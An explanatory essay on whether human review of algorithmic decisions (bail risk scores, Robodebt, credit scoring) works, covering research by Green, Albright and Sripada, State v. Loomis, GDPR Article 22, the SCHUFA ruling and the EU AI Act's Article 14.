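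This is a good reply if the question is how to predict, but a court may owe a defendant more than an accurate prediction. If a judge detains five people because each has an 80% risk, on average one of them would have done nothing wrong. He might at least want someone to listen to why he thinks he is different. However, a human judge may also generalise, and less carefully, by detaining him because he resembles a previous defendant. If individual justice requires a judge who really considers each case, having a person sign the decision isn't enough.

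### Officials follow rules too

In a 1987 talk, Winograd compared rule-based AI to a bureaucracy. Morozov explains in his Boston Review essay that both work best where there is little ambiguity, emotion or context. A clerk filling in a form and a program following if-then rules both have to ignore whatever the form or rules don't cover.

The comparison also weakens the case for replacing the program with a clerk. Officials may apply a rule they can see is wrong because their managers require it or because they don't care, as Robodebt's officials did when they kept averaging people's income. Requiring a human decision in such an organisation may only add another person who follows the rule.

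Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes a dilemma for "street-level bureaucrats" such as judges, police officers and social workers. They are supposed to treat everyone alike, which requires fixed rules, but also to respond to individual circumstances, which requires discretion. Discretion lets a social worker help someone whose situation the rules don't cover, but it also lets a prejudiced one treat people unfairly, so organisations have reason to limit it. Green cites the view that there is no objective way to balance rules and discretion.

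Brian Cantwell Smith advised using reckoning systems, his term for machines that calculate without understanding, only for tasks that reckoning can do, and leaving people responsible for tasks that require judgement. He worried that we would rely on machines where judgement was needed, and that people who were too impressed by machines would begin to expect only reckoning from each other.

This advice is hard to apply because many jobs mix reckoning and judgement. Predicting whether a defendant will return to court seems to be reckoning, and the algorithm usually does it better. Deciding how much risk justifies keeping an unconvicted person in jail requires a judgement about values. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, people had already made part of that judgement when they chose the score at which the algorithm would recommend detention. So one way to follow Smith is to have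 people spend less time checking individual predictions and more time deciding what the system should predict and what to do with the result.

### Who answers for the decision?

Including a person in the process also gives everyone someone to blame. It may seem that nobody is responsible for a decision a machine makes alone, unless the machine itself could be.

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Chandra Sripada argues that a machine that learns by reinforcement can't truly be morally responsible for doing harm. Sripada imagines an agent whose reward function, the rule that assigns its rewards, gives more for cheese than for grapes. If the agent knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it can only choose the cheese. Learning can improve how it gets cheese but can't change what earns the reward. Similarly, an agent with a bad reward function can't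 knowingly and competently do good instead, which is why Sripada thinks it isn't responsible. Engineers could let the agent revise its reward function, but it would need a further standard for choosing a new one, and the engineers would have set that too.

Sripada thinks the same conclusion would apply to people if we are also reinforcement learners, which he considers an open question. Some readers will reject the argument for this reason, since it could excuse everybody. Even if it does, we can still ask who has to explain a decision, compensate the victims and prevent it from happening again. An agent with no money or legal standing can't compensate anyone, so these duties fall on the people and organisations that build and use it.

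A person who approves a machine's decisions may be poorly placed to supply what the machine lacks. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they didn't. Recommendations to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40%. Albright suggests that judges may have felt safer because they could share the blame for a mistake with the algorithm. Green describes the reverse problem, in which agencies and companies use a low-level official's approval to avoid answering for a faulty system. If both happen, the official could blame the algorithm for a harmful decision while the agency or company blames the official.

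Courts have tried to keep responsibility with people. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score when sentencing a man who couldn't examine how the tool's developer had calculated it. The court required warnings about the tool's limits and said the score must not determine the sentence. Daly, in *Artificial Administration in Action*, sees this as an attempt to fit the tool to the moral judgement that sentencing requires, whereas those behind Robodebt paid too little attention to the norms of administrative justice. The warnings work only if judges can tell how much weight to give a score, and the bail studies suggest that many can't.

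### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, as Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* explains. The right has exceptions, such as when a contract makes the processing necessary or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can usually demand that a human intervene, and can contest the decision.

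In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommended, which the word "solely" had seemed to allow. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had automatically calculated the probability that a woman would repay a loan. A lender had turned her down. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

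Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further by specifying what oversight should involve. It covers "high-risk" systems, including many used for credit, hiring and public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret or reject its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

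This article doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of regulated products.

Green's findings raise doubts about both laws. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, including the GDPR and an early draft of the AI Act. He found that they rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and that most research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies require. Governments can then adopt a faulty algorithm more easily, because having a person involved makes it look safe.

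The SCHUFA ruling deals with part of this problem, because a company can no longer avoid Article 22 by using an employee who nearly always follows the score. But the law's main remedy is still to bring in another person, who may be no better at judging the score than the first. The ruling also gives lenders a reason to have their staff depart from the scores more often, since this could avoid Article 22 even if the staff, like most of the bail judges, made the decisions worse.

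Article 14 does mention automation bias, but the doctors in Pakistan still followed bad advice after taking a course on AI. Much will depend on how regulators interpret "effectively". They could accept a training certificate and a stop button, or ask for evidence that the people in charge catch more mistakes than they introduce. An organisation could collect such evidence with a comparison like Angelova and colleagues', if it has enough cases and can measure the outcomes.

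Green would require that evidence before a government agency starts using an algorithm. The agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show that any planned human oversight works. It would then need public review and approval. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is badly suited to the task, the agency shouldn't use it even with a person checking every case. This moves human judgement to a stage where people can consider the whole system without a queue of cases to decide. The process would also slow the adoption of useful algorithms, including some that would make better predictions than the officials who now decide alone.
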